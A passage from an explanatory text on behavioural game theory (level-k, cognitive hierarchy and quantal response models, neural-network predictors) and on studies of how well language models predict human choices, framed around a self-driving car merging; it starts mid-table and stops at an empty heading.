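|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 94% | 96% | 18% | 16% |
| 44 | 6% | 8% | 82% | 80% |

The match is close, but these shares were chosen to fit the data, and each percentage comes from only about 25 students. The fit shows only that level-k can produce the pattern, which is weaker evidence than predicting it in advance. The explanation is still plausible. Row is drawn to the 320 cents, Column anticipates this, and hardly anyone in Row's position takes the third step of expecting Right and playing Bottom.

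### Cognitive hierarchy

Level-k models assume that a level-2 player believes everyone else is at level 1. This is odd, because someone who can imagine a person thinking one step ahead can also imagine a person not thinking ahead at all. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004, *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*), a player at level k instead best responds to a mixture of all the levels from 0 to k − 1. The player knows the relative proportions of these lower levels but is unaware that anyone else is at level k or above.

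The model uses a Poisson distribution for the levels, so that

share of players at level k = exp(−τ) × τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). This gives the model a single parameter. It also makes each level τ/k times as common as the level below. At τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many people at level 1 as at level 0, but only 0.75 times as many at level 2 as at level 1, and half as many at level 3 as at level 2. An earlier paper on the model, *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, derives the Poisson distribution from the idea that working memory makes each further step harder than the one before.

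Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. In the guessing game with τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player, so that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. The player therefore expects an average of

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40,

and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. A level-2 player in the level-k model guesses 22.2. The gap widens at higher levels.

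| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Guess, level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the level-k model, players who think further ahead guess closer to 0, so past a certain point more thinking makes them do worse. In the cognitive hierarchy model, their guesses level off at about 22.3, because higher-level players leave out less of the population, so their beliefs approach the truth and their guesses approach the winning number. The model predicts an average guess of 33.5 for the whole population, a little below the 36.7 in Nagel's experiment.

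An AI system that responds to people should reason like a player near the top of this hierarchy. It needs an accurate estimate of how many people are at each level, and it gains nothing by assuming that they reason as far as it can.

### Quantal level-k

Both models so far have players respond perfectly to their beliefs, apart from errors that take no account of cost. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson combined limited thinking with quantal response in 1994, and Wright and Leyton-Brown call the result *quantal level-k*. It has three levels:

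1. Level-0 players choose every action with equal probability.
2. Level-1 players expect the others to be at level 0 and respond quantally, with precision λ₁.
3. Level-2 players expect the others to respond quantally to level 0, but with a precision that may differ from λ₁. They then respond quantally to this expected behaviour, with a precision λ₂ of their own.

Level-2 players attribute a precision μ to the others, which represents their belief about how careful other people are. If μ is below λ₁, they believe the others are more careless than they really are. The model has five parameters, which are the three precisions and the population shares of levels 1 and 2.

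To see what μ does, take the earlier game in which Row gets 4 for matching on Up and Left. With all three precisions at 1, a level-1 Row plays Up with probability 0.82, and a level-2 Column, who judges Row's precision correctly, plays Left with probability 0.35. These are the first two numbers in the calculation that led to this game's QRE, but quantal level-k stops there instead of continuing until the players' choices are consistent with each other.

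Now suppose Column underestimates Row, with μ = 0.3. Column expects Up with probability only 0.61, sees less reason to avoid Left, and plays it with probability 0.44.

People do seem to underestimate each other in this way. When Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted quantal level-k to data from ten experimental studies, with payoffs in cents, level-1 players had a precision of 0.16, but level-2 players behaved as if it were 0.05. One explanation is that thinking two steps ahead is hard, so people misjudge what others will do. The other, which Stahl and Wilson preferred, is that level-2 players know that some of the others are at level 0, and a low μ is the model's only way of representing this. Both explanations lead to the same behaviour in the example, because Column would also expect Up with probability 0.61 if Column thought that 65 percent of the people playing Row were at level 0 and 35 percent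 at level 1.

*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) experimentally tests a related model in which players systematically underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. The cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this model. The experiments found significant evidence of such underestimation, but only in some games.

### The choice of level 0

The predictions for every higher level depend on what the modeller assumes about level 0. In the guessing game, assuming that level-0 players all pick 100 instead of averaging 50 would double every higher level's guess.

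Misjudging a person's level by one changes the predicted guess by a few points in the guessing game, but in traffic it could cause a collision. Suppose an automated car and the driver in the next lane must commit at the same moment to going or giving way, and each prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. If a level-0 driver holds speed without looking, a level-1 driver gives way, a level-2 driver goes and a level-3 driver gives way. An error of one level therefore reverses the prediction. If the modeller instead assumes that a level-0 driver slows down when unsure, all of these predictions reverse.

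Assuming that level-0 players choose at random is convenient because it requires no knowledge of the game, and it sometimes predicts behaviour well. In the traveler's dilemma, where the player with the higher claim pays a penalty, a level-1 player expects the other player to be equally likely to make any claim from 180 to 300 cents. Raising a claim by a cent gains the level-1 player a cent if the other player claims more, but it also makes the penalty more likely. The best claim is 290 or 291 cents when the penalty is 5 cents, and 180 cents when the penalty is 180 cents. A single step of reasoning therefore predicts the large difference that Goeree and Holt found between the two versions.

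But with the small penalty, most of the students claimed exactly 300. No level above 0 would do that, because 299 is always at least as good. A level-0 player who chooses at random would claim 300 only one time in 121. Many of these students probably noticed that the two players earn the most in total if both claim 300, and thought no further.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, looked for better assumptions about level 0 that would apply to any game. They considered simple rules that a person could follow without forming a belief about what the other player will do. The best combination of yes-or-no rules had four:

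- take the action with the highest possible payoff
- take the action with the best worst case
- take an action that can lead to the most equal payoffs
- in a symmetric game, take the action that would be best if both players did the same.

In the traveler's dilemma with the 5-cent penalty, the highest possible payoff is 304 cents, for claiming 299 against 300. Claiming 180 gives the highest guaranteed payoff. If both players make the same claim, they earn the most by claiming 300. Equal payoffs are possible at every claim, so the fairness rule doesn't favor any of them, and the model leaves it out. A level-0 player is therefore more likely to choose 180, 299 or 300 than any other number. How much more likely depends on the weight of each rule, and the remaining weight goes to random play.

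The researchers estimated these weights from 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games and tested the models on held-out games. Adding the four rules greatly improved the predictions of level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and a quantal version of the cognitive hierarchy. The researchers had chosen the rules to improve only the quantal version, but the other two models improved even more. The fairness rule had the largest weight of the four. Adding the two remaining candidates, minimising the largest possible regret and maximising the players' total payoff, made predictions on new games worse. Predictions improved again when the researchers also let the size of the payoffs count, so that an action with nearly the highest possible payoff was attractive too.

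The estimated share of people at level 0 also rose, from 32 percent with random play to 37 percent with the four rules and 58 percent with payoff sizes included. These estimates suggest that a large part of the population chooses without working out what the other player will do. Many economists had treated level-0 players as existing only in other players' minds, as a starting point for their reasoning.

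The 58 percent figure calls for some caution, because a richer description of level 0 can also fit people who belong at other levels. Someone who ignores the other player and someone who expects the other player to cooperate may both choose the action with the highest possible payoff. Level-0 play can also take some thought, such as working out which outcome in a table of payoffs is fairest.

More direct evidence on level 0 is mixed. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a study by Marina Agranov, Andrew Caplin and Chloe Tergiman in which players of the guessing game had an incentive to choose quickly and could revise their choice later. Their early choices did not differ significantly from random play. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski had teammates send each other written arguments for a number, and the level-0 choices in those messages were clearly not random. The messages also showed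 that higher-level players had a fairly accurate idea of what level-0 players would do.

Rules that use only payoffs also leave out the effect of how actions are labelled. Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo Arjona and Robert Sugden studied three games in which only the labels distinguished one action from another. Players had to choose the same action in one game and different actions in another, and the third was hide-and-seek. A model with a single description of level 0 and a fixed share of players at each level could not explain behaviour in all three. The labels may have attracted people differently in each game, or people may have thought further ahead in some games than in others.

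### Is a level a personal trait?

An AI system may not be able to measure a person's level in one situation and use it to predict their behaviour in another. In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between them. If Ann had a higher level than Bob in one family, that did not help to predict who would have the higher level in the other. Direct tests of strategic reasoning generally didn't predict people's levels either. Levels were fairly consistent across the games in one family, but not in the other. Georganas and colleagues concluded that the use of level-k reasoning varies by game, which makes prediction difficult.

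A person's level also depends on the opponent. In *Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels* (2012), Marina Agranov, Elizabeth Potamites, Andrew Schotter and Chloe Tergiman changed what players of the guessing game believed about their opponents. Players took more steps of reasoning when they expected more sophisticated opponents. A player who could take five steps has no reason to do so against people who pick at random, so a low level may reflect a low opinion of the others rather than limited ability. Drivers may reason differently about a car they recognise as automated, and people may change their level when they play against a language model.

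Defenders of level-k can answer that the theory doesn't need levels to be a personal trait. On this view, ability limits how many steps of reasoning a person can take, beliefs about the other players determine how many the person does take, and the model describes how a population behaves in a new game. Individuals could change levels from game to game while the share of people at each level stayed roughly the same. Camerer and colleagues' average of 1.5 steps is a claim about populations.

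But the population average doesn't seem to be stable either. When Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the Poisson cognitive hierarchy to each of their ten sets of experiments, they estimated τ at below 1 in eight of them and 1.43 in another. Their estimate for all the data together was between 0.70 and 0.76, about half of what Camerer and colleagues recommended. An average that low would put nearly half of all players at level 0. The estimate was only 0.22 for the four games with more than five actions per player.

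A stable average level of reasoning would be more useful to an economist predicting a crowd than to a self-driving car facing one driver. The car could start from the share of people at each level and revise its estimate as it watches the driver, but an estimate formed at a merge may not apply to the same driver at the next junction.

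## Which models predict people best?

A human model helps the merging car only if it predicts drivers whose behaviour was not used to build it. Researchers have tested quantal response and level-k models this way, mostly on laboratory games. The best hand-written models combine both ideas. Neural networks trained on enough choices predict better still, but most of their advantage disappears once the hand-written models let people's precision vary between games.

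### Testing on new games

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled 13,863 choices from ten studies, in which people played a total of 142 two-player games without repeating them. They compared QRE, level-k, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, quantal level-k and *noisy introspection*, a model by Goeree and Holt in which each further step of reasoning about the other player is noisier than the last.

They split the games into ten parts, estimated each model's parameters from nine of them and tested its predictions on the tenth, until every part had served as the test. They repeated this procedure nine more times with different splits. Holding games out matters because a flexible model can fit quirks of the training games that don't recur elsewhere. A model's rank on the training games matched its rank on the test games only 45 percent of the time. One eight-parameter version of quantal level-k ranked fifth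 on the training games and 14th on the test games.

The score is the *likelihood*, the product of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices people made. If two people each choose among three actions, and the model gave their choices probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the likelihood is 0.2. Random guessing gives 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.11, so the choices are 1.8 times as likely under the model. Quantal level-k, the best of the five models, made the held-out choices about 5 × 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely as random guessing did. The ratio is so large because each tenth of the data holds about 1,400 choices, and a factor of only about 1.2 per choice is multiplied that many times. In a game with three actions, the model typically gives a probability of 0.40 to the action a person takes, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

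Wright and Leyton-Brown found that in 82 percent of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to something that at least one person did. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so they added to the Nash model a chance that a player picks an action at random. The best fit put well over half the weight on this random part. They also let the Nash model use whichever equilibrium fit the test data best, which nobody could do when making a real prediction. Quantal level-k still did significantly better on the pooled data and in six of the ten studies. One of the studies where the Nash model did well had an unusual group of players, fourth- and fifth-year finance and accounting students.

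### Combining the two ideas

QRE and noisy introspection, which assume that people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff (quantal errors), beat level-k and the cognitive hierarchy, which assume step-by-step reasoning, in five of the datasets and lost to them in five others. Quantal level-k combines the two ideas and generally beat the models that use only one, which suggests that the ideas capture different things about behaviour. Wright and Leyton-Brown concluded that both are valuable for predicting people. They believe that people actually reason step by step, but they are less sure about quantal errors, which may simply approximate people's mistakes more closely than uniform errors do.

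Oddly, level-2 players in the fitted quantal level-k model seemed to underestimate the precision of level-1 players. So Wright and Leyton-Brown tried 29 versions of the model, including the original, and recommended a *quantal cognitive hierarchy* with only two parameters. In this version, everyone above level 0 has the same precision λ and judges the others' precision correctly. Each player responds to the true mixture of the levels below, and the levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ.

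The new model made the held-out choices about 66 times as likely as quantal level-k did. Over 1,400 choices that is an improvement of just 0.3 percent per choice, so accuracy is a weak reason to switch. A stronger reason is that the new model predicts at least as well with two parameters as quantal level-k did with five. It also removes the odd underestimate of precision. When players can take account of level 0 directly, a single precision of about 0.20 is enough for all of them. As Stahl and Wilson had thought, the underestimate was probably quantal level-k's substitute for players' knowledge that some people are at level 0. A few versions with seven or more parameters scored higher, but their scores varied much more from one split of the games to another.

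The precision of 0.20 applies to payoffs measured in US cents. If one of two actions is worth 10 cents more, a player above level 0 takes it 88 percent of the time. The recommended τ of 1.12 puts 33 percent of people at level 0, close to the 32 percent from quantal level-k.

These shares help explain the dispute over the average number of reasoning steps, τ. The ordinary cognitive hierarchy model estimated τ at only 0.70 to 0.76, which put nearly half of all people at level 0. But in that model only level-0 players make mistakes, so it overestimates their share when higher-level players are careless. Adding quantal errors brings the share down to a third. The share was hard to reduce further, and Wright and Leyton-Brown think we should take seriously the possibility that many people don't reason about the other player. Earlier estimates of the share ranged from 0 to 42 percent.

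### Neural networks that read the payoff table

Each of these models starts from a theory of how people think. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, instead trained a neural network to predict the probability of each action directly from the payoff table. Later papers call this network GameNet.

An ordinary network did badly on new games because it overfitted the training data. It treats the top and bottom rows of a table as unrelated inputs, so it has to learn everything separately for each position. GameNet applies the same weights to every cell, so reordering the rows only reorders the predictions, and one network can handle tables of any size. Hartford and colleagues also give the network, at each cell, the highest value in that cell's row and column so that it can compare actions.

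Hartford and colleagues trained GameNet on choices from nine studies. With two hidden layers, it predicted choices in held-out games significantly better than a quantal cognitive hierarchy with hand-written rules for level 0. The improvement was considerably larger than the one those rules had brought. Adding layers that represent reasoning about the opponent made the test predictions worse, so the best network had none of them. Hartford and colleagues concluded that GameNet predicted people in a substantially different way from earlier successful models.

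This doesn't necessarily count against level-k, because *ElementaryNet* (D'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) showed that GameNet can reason strategically without those extra layers. With suitable weights, its ordinary layers pick out the action that offers the opponent the highest possible payoff, and then respond quantally to that action.

They then built *ElementaryNet*, a network that provably can't do this. Each of its four branches first reduces the two players' payoffs in every cell to one number. In one version, the four numbers are the player's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum and their difference. A player needs the opponent's payoffs to work out what the opponent will do, and their own payoffs to choose a good response. No branch has both separately, and the model combines the branches only by averaging their predictions at the end.

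D'Eon and colleagues tested the networks on 26,553 choices in 366 games. ElementaryNet alone predicted worse than a two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy, but with a single level of strategic players on top, it did about as well as GameNet. So good predictions in these games require a model of people reasoning about each other, and one explicit step was enough when the network had learned a rich description of level 0. A second or third step made ElementaryNet worse, possibly through overfitting. GameNet also improved substantially with a strategic layer this time, so the 2016 result may have reflected a shortage of data more than how people reason.

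### Precision varies from game to game

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected far more data on simpler games. They generated 2,416 games by computer, each with two actions per player, and recruited 4,900 people online to play 20 of them each, which produced 93,460 choices. Players met a new opponent every time and got no feedback between games, so they had little chance to learn. The games covered many ways for two players to rank the outcomes, but every game had an equilibrium in which both players choose a single action, which excludes matching games like the one between Row and Column.

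A neural network trained on these choices was the benchmark for other models. A model's *completeness* is its improvement over random guessing as a share of the network's improvement.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 with quantal response | 82% |
| Level-2 with quantal response and possibly wrong beliefs about others' precision | 86% |
| Level-1 with a different λ for each game | 91% |
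| Level-2 with a different λ and a different belief about others' precision for each game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with everything above varying by game | 97% |
| Neural network | 100% by definition |

All the models between the Nash equilibrium and the neural network also include risk aversion.

A score of 100 percent doesn't mean perfect prediction. Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the squared errors, which imply that the network's prediction for a game typically missed the share of people choosing an action by 8.5 percentage points. The level-2 model in the third row missed by 13.5 points, and always predicting 50 percent missed by 30. The Nash equilibrium did even worse, missing by 40 points, presumably because it often predicts that everybody will choose the same action. Some of the error is due to chance. About 39 people played each game, so even a perfect prediction of 50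 percent would typically be off by 8 points.

For the models in the lower half of the table, Zhu and colleagues kept the logit formula but replaced its constant λ with a small neural network. The network takes a game's payoff table and outputs a λ for that game, which the formula combines with the expected payoffs to calculate probabilities. In the level-1 model, this change closed half the gap to the full neural network. Letting people's own precision vary helped more than letting their beliefs about others' precision vary. Level-k and QRE performed almost equally well. When both used a constant λ and allowed for risk aversion and possibly wrong beliefs about others' precision, each scored about 86 percent in the preprint.

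So people's precision varies from game to game, as Lerner's proposal to let λ depend on the situation predicts. Precision was lower in games that take more steps of reasoning to solve, involve harder trade-offs between outcomes, or have widely varying payoffs. It was higher when one equilibrium gave both players the most they could get. Zhu and colleagues combined these features into an index of a game's complexity. In a second experiment, 1,008 new people played 500 new games, and they took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games with a high index.

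The index is still a rough guide. Its correlations with response time and uncertainty were only 0.23 and 0.24, and the features explained a third of the variation in λ. The index may also partly measure the scale of the payoffs. In the preprint, λ tended to fall as the player's highest possible payoff rose. That would happen if people take more care when the stakes are higher, but the increase is smaller than the logit formula assumes. Even so, models trained on the first experiment did about as well on the 500 new games as on held-out games from the first.

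### Centaur

Networks of this kind need a payoff table as input, and most situations don't come with one. A language model can take a description in words instead. With *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover human behaviour much more broadly by further training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a dataset of psychology experiments.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, acknowledges that Centaur does remarkably well on its creators' own benchmark, the "cognitive decathlon", and appears to predict the decisions of some participants in the test data. It disputes what this success means, on theoretical grounds. Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. According to the critique, they argue that a model that reproduces human behaviour probably also shares something with the mechanisms of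 human thought.

The smaller models give reason to doubt that inference, because their accurate predictions were compatible with more than one account of how people decide. Quantal level-k predicted well while assigning players a belief about others' precision that later looked like an artefact. GameNet predicted well without an explicit reasoning layer, but this turned out to be weak evidence about whether people reason strategically.

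How a model arrives at its predictions matters when the situation is new, even to an engineer who only wants accurate predictions. Suppose a participant has chosen the left option nine times in a row. A model could predict the tenth choice correctly because it has learned how people respond to rewards, or because it has learned that participants tend to repeat their choices. If the instructions then change so that the right option pays more, only a model that has learned about rewards should predict a switch. An engineer could test the model by changing only the instructions and comparing its predictions with the choices of people who read the new version.

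### What a planner gets from each kind of model

The two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy needs the least data, though one small study may not be enough to estimate even a single parameter. The 400 choices in the smallest of Wright and Leyton-Brown's datasets left τ very uncertain. Neural networks need much more data. GameNet overfitted when it had more than two hidden layers, and Zhu and colleagues had over 90,000 choices for games with only eight payoffs each. Data from repeated interaction can help. *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (Kolumbus and Noti, 2019) reports that standard networks predicted individual players' next actions in unseen games more accurately than established models from behavioural economics. When the networks had only a short record of play, as a car would after meeting a driver for a few seconds, they also needed information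 about the game's payoffs.

A formula at least behaves in a known way outside the range of its training data. Suppose all the data come from merges in which a collision has a payoff of −20 for the driver, and the car is now in a merge where that payoff is −100. The logit formula will predict fewer failures to yield. This may be wrong for inattentive drivers, but the engineer can see the assumption and correct for it. A plain neural network isn't constrained to predict fewer failures, or even to change its predictions in a consistent direction. Zhu and colleagues' games paid between 1 and 50 points and never involved a loss, so their network has no data on how people respond to a payoff of −20.

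If a hybrid uses a network to set λ and the logit formula to compute the probabilities, better actions remain more likely than worse ones as long as λ is positive. The engineer can also check whether the λ for each situation makes sense, whereas in a plain network they can inspect only the final probability. ElementaryNet falls between the two because it separates strategic from non-strategic behaviour, but the part that describes level 0 is still a black box.

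Evidence from outside games also suggests that theory and learning work well together. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), which reviews human models for robotics and control, concluded that machine learning can predict decisions better given enough data, and that psychological theory is likely to improve it further. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) combined machine learning with a behavioural theory called BEAST. The resulting model generalised to experimental contexts absent from its training data, and predicted decisions there better than direct generalisation from the data did. For a car that will meet unrecorded situations, this is a stronger argument for including theory than a small gain in familiar situations would be.

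Prediction also takes computing time. Wright and Leyton-Brown left out one study in which each player had 200 to 800 actions, because expected payoffs depended on up to 640,000 outcomes per game and several models became too slow to compute. A driver's possible speeds and positions can easily produce that many combinations, and a self-driving car has to decide within about a second.

### From the laboratory to the road

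Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who played a game once, for small stakes, and could see the payoffs. A payoff point was worth between 1 and 10 cents in Wright and Leyton-Brown's ten studies, and the bonus in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was at most 50 cents. A driver has no payoff table and much less time, but has merged thousands of times and could be hurt. Higher stakes and experience should make the driver more precise than a laboratory player, but time pressure should make the driver less precise, so the laboratory estimates of λ don't show whether the right value for a driver is higher or lower. The finding that precision depends on the situation is more likely to hold outside the laboratory than any particular estimate of λ.

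The scores also pose a problem for the car because they measure average accuracy. If a model predicts that 97 percent of drivers will yield and the true figure is 93 percent, the squared error is 0.0016, less than a quarter of the neural network's average in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Yet that small error makes the car merge when it should wait.

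## Do language models and people predict each other correctly?

Centaur was specially trained on psychology experiments, but an engineer could also use a general-purpose language model without extra training. The engineer would describe the merge and the driver in the next lane, then ask for the probability that the driver yields.

Studies of language models and human behaviour often mix up how a model plays a game, how well it predicts people, and how people play against it. In the merging example, these are what the model would do in the driver's seat, what it predicts the driver will do, and what the driver does after noticing that the car is automated. A model could drive very well and still overestimate the person in the next lane. It could also predict perfectly how drivers treat each other but be wrong about how they treat a machine.

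### Predicting which gamble people choose

The simplest test of prediction uses choices in which the chooser doesn't have to anticipate what anyone else will do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) took 9,831 problems from a large dataset of choices between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $10. Each problem had been answered by at least 15 people. They asked five language models from 2024 which gamble a participant would choose, and compared the predictions with the share of people who had chosen each gamble.

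When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting how people would choose between bets, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that has the highest expected value. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.) People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that choice, and GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices. GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the bet with the higher expected value, but real people do so much less reliably.

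Many people dislike risk, so taking a safe $5 over a gamble worth slightly more on average isn't necessarily a mistake. "Rational" in the paper's title means maximising expected value, so the gap reflects people's tastes as well as their errors, and a planner needs to predict both.

GPT-4o's predictions did capture some of the ways people deviate from maximizing expected value. Their mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 0.26 for assuming that everyone takes the gamble with the higher expected value. Part of the remaining error probably comes from overconfident predictions. In a check on 1,000 problems, models that reasoned step by step gave the same answer every time. Liu and colleagues therefore asked only once per problem, which made each prediction effectively 0 or 100 percent. If 65 percent of people choose the first gamble, a prediction of 100 percent has a squared error of 0.12,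 but a prediction of 50 percent has an error of only 0.02. Three of the models had a lower squared error when they answered many times without reasoning first, even though those answers correlated less with people's choices.

Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the models' predictions were only slightly less rational when Liu and colleagues asked what share of people would choose each gamble. When they asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to the humans' actual choices.

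An all-or-nothing prediction is of little use to the merging car, whose decision depends on a few percentage points.

### Why the error is hard to see

People also expect others to be more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues (2017) in which participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of sweets, and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. For example, taking X over two other sweets together suggests a stronger liking than taking X over one.

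One can calculate a ranking by assuming that the person chooses by the logit formula and using Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices. The participants' ranking correlated at 0.98 with the calculated one. GPT-4o's ranking, with step-by-step reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with the participants'. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, so that people were choosing what to avoid, the correlation was still 0.87.

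If GPT-4o explains why somebody did something, a human reader will tend to find the explanation sensible because it is close to the one the reader would have given. For the same reason, the reader may well find its predictions sensible even where people behave differently. Asking people how plausible a model's predictions are is therefore a poor test of the model. Liu and colleagues suspect that training on human raters' preferences makes this worse by teaching models what people expect of others instead of what people do, but they didn't test this.

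Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict choices in the 9,831 gambles, so we don't know whether people would have done better than GPT-4o. They cite an earlier study, by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than people are in their own choices. That suggests human forecasters would make a similar error, though perhaps a smaller one.

### Guessing against described opponents

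In the gambles, the models only had to predict a choice. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play the guessing game, in which the winner comes closest to a set fraction of the average guess. Each model played 16 versions from earlier experiments with people, 50 times each. The researchers described the original participants to the model as its opponents.

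HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* summarises the result as models playing "too smart" and losing because they overestimate how logical people are. Four of the five models did guess lower than people in the versions where Alekseenko and colleagues compared averages. But a player who predicts people correctly should also guess lower than they do, because the winning number is a fraction of their average. It is fairer to compare the models' guesses with the winning number, which we can calculate from the human averages. Each row below describes a game with 18 players.

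| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 42.1 |
| Students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

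Llama guessed far too high throughout. The other four models guessed too low in the second and fourth rows, and they overestimated the game theorists most clearly. But three of the four guessed slightly too high against the economics students, and their errors went both ways in the first row. These averages also hide a lot of variation. Gemini's average of 13.4 looks perfect, but its guesses had a standard deviation of 19.5, so many of them must have missed badly.

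The instructions make it hard to tell what the models believed about their opponents, because each model was told that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as the other players. In one version, the opponents had scored low on a test of whether people question their first instinct. Claude replied that, as someone with a low score, it would go with its first instinct, and chose 35. It was imitating its opponents rather than predicting their choices and then choosing the best response. Asking the model what average it expects would measure prediction alone.

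The models show a different weakness in the two-player versions. With two players, two thirds of the average is always nearer to the lower guess, so 0 can never lose, whatever the opponent guesses. Yet against first-year students, all the models except Llama averaged between 21 and 26. They would still have beaten most of the students, whose average was 35.6, but overestimating people can't explain why they missed an argument that doesn't depend on predicting the opponent.

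### What newer models do

All of these models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Among the models Liu and colleagues tested, more capable models generally made predictions closer to the highest expected value. The correlation was 0.57 for Llama 3 8B (the smallest model), 0.80 for Llama 3 70B and 0.94 for GPT-4o. If that pattern has continued, newer models may overestimate people's rationality even more. But they may also have learned more about how people decide, and studies from 2026 give only indirect evidence on which effect is stronger.

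Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested whether four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, can respond to an opponent who thinks a given number of steps ahead. Common games are poorly suited to this because the models have probably read about them, and because different levels often lead to the same action. In the earlier traffic example, a driver who goes could be at level 0 or level 2. Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which up to about ten levels each have their own action. In one, a player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent. A level-0 player asks for 70, level 1 asks for 68, level 2 asks for 66, and so on.

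When the instructions described the opponent's level, three of the models chose the correct action in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41 to 54 percent, but it was usually just one reasoning step short. The models' best responses were generally correct, and their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. They were right in 80 to 91 percent of trials in the game just described, but in only 10 to 18 percent in an auction and under 3 percent in a bargaining game. In the auction they were usually within one level of the right answer. An error of one level may be acceptable in some settings, but it would reverse the prediction in the traffic example.

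A self-driving car is in this harder position, because nobody tells it how far ahead a driver thinks. Real drivers would also be harder to predict than Zhang and Sarkar's opponents, which were computer simulations with a fixed level. The results above are for simulations that rarely made mistakes, and accuracy fell when the simulations made more. Georganas and colleagues also found that people's levels can change from one game to the next. But the models did better in trials where they explicitly considered what the opponent expected of them, so prompting them to do this might help.

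Another possible shortcut is to ask a model to choose as a person would and use its choice as the prediction. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether newer models' choices have the same structure as people's. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam, with the purchase presented as either a treat or a practical necessity. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was presented as a treat, and the average model did so more than twice as often.

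According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues used, this happens because a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. They tested ten of the models for both changes by varying price and quality, using five wordings to suggest a treat. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes. A shop that simulated its customers with a model that didn't show both might correctly predict that a "treat yourself" sign sells more of the expensive jam, but misjudge how many customers a higher price would drive away.

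Simulated people may also be too much alike. Teo's working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), tested the older Qwen 2.5 models on the guessing game. Each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, whereas people's were spread over several levels. Raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, only widened the clusters. Mixing several differently configured models came closer to the human spread. The draft covers one family of models and deserves little weight by itself, but Liu and colleagues' models similarly gave one answer to a question that divides people.

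Adding noise to a language model's predictions, as quantal response does with best responses, might correct for excessive rationality, but models also differ from people in other ways. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists studies, mostly from their abstracts, in which models were fairer or more cooperative than people. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. Adding noise would push the 65 percent towards 50 but could not bring it down to 37.

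### Why beating bots is different from predicting people

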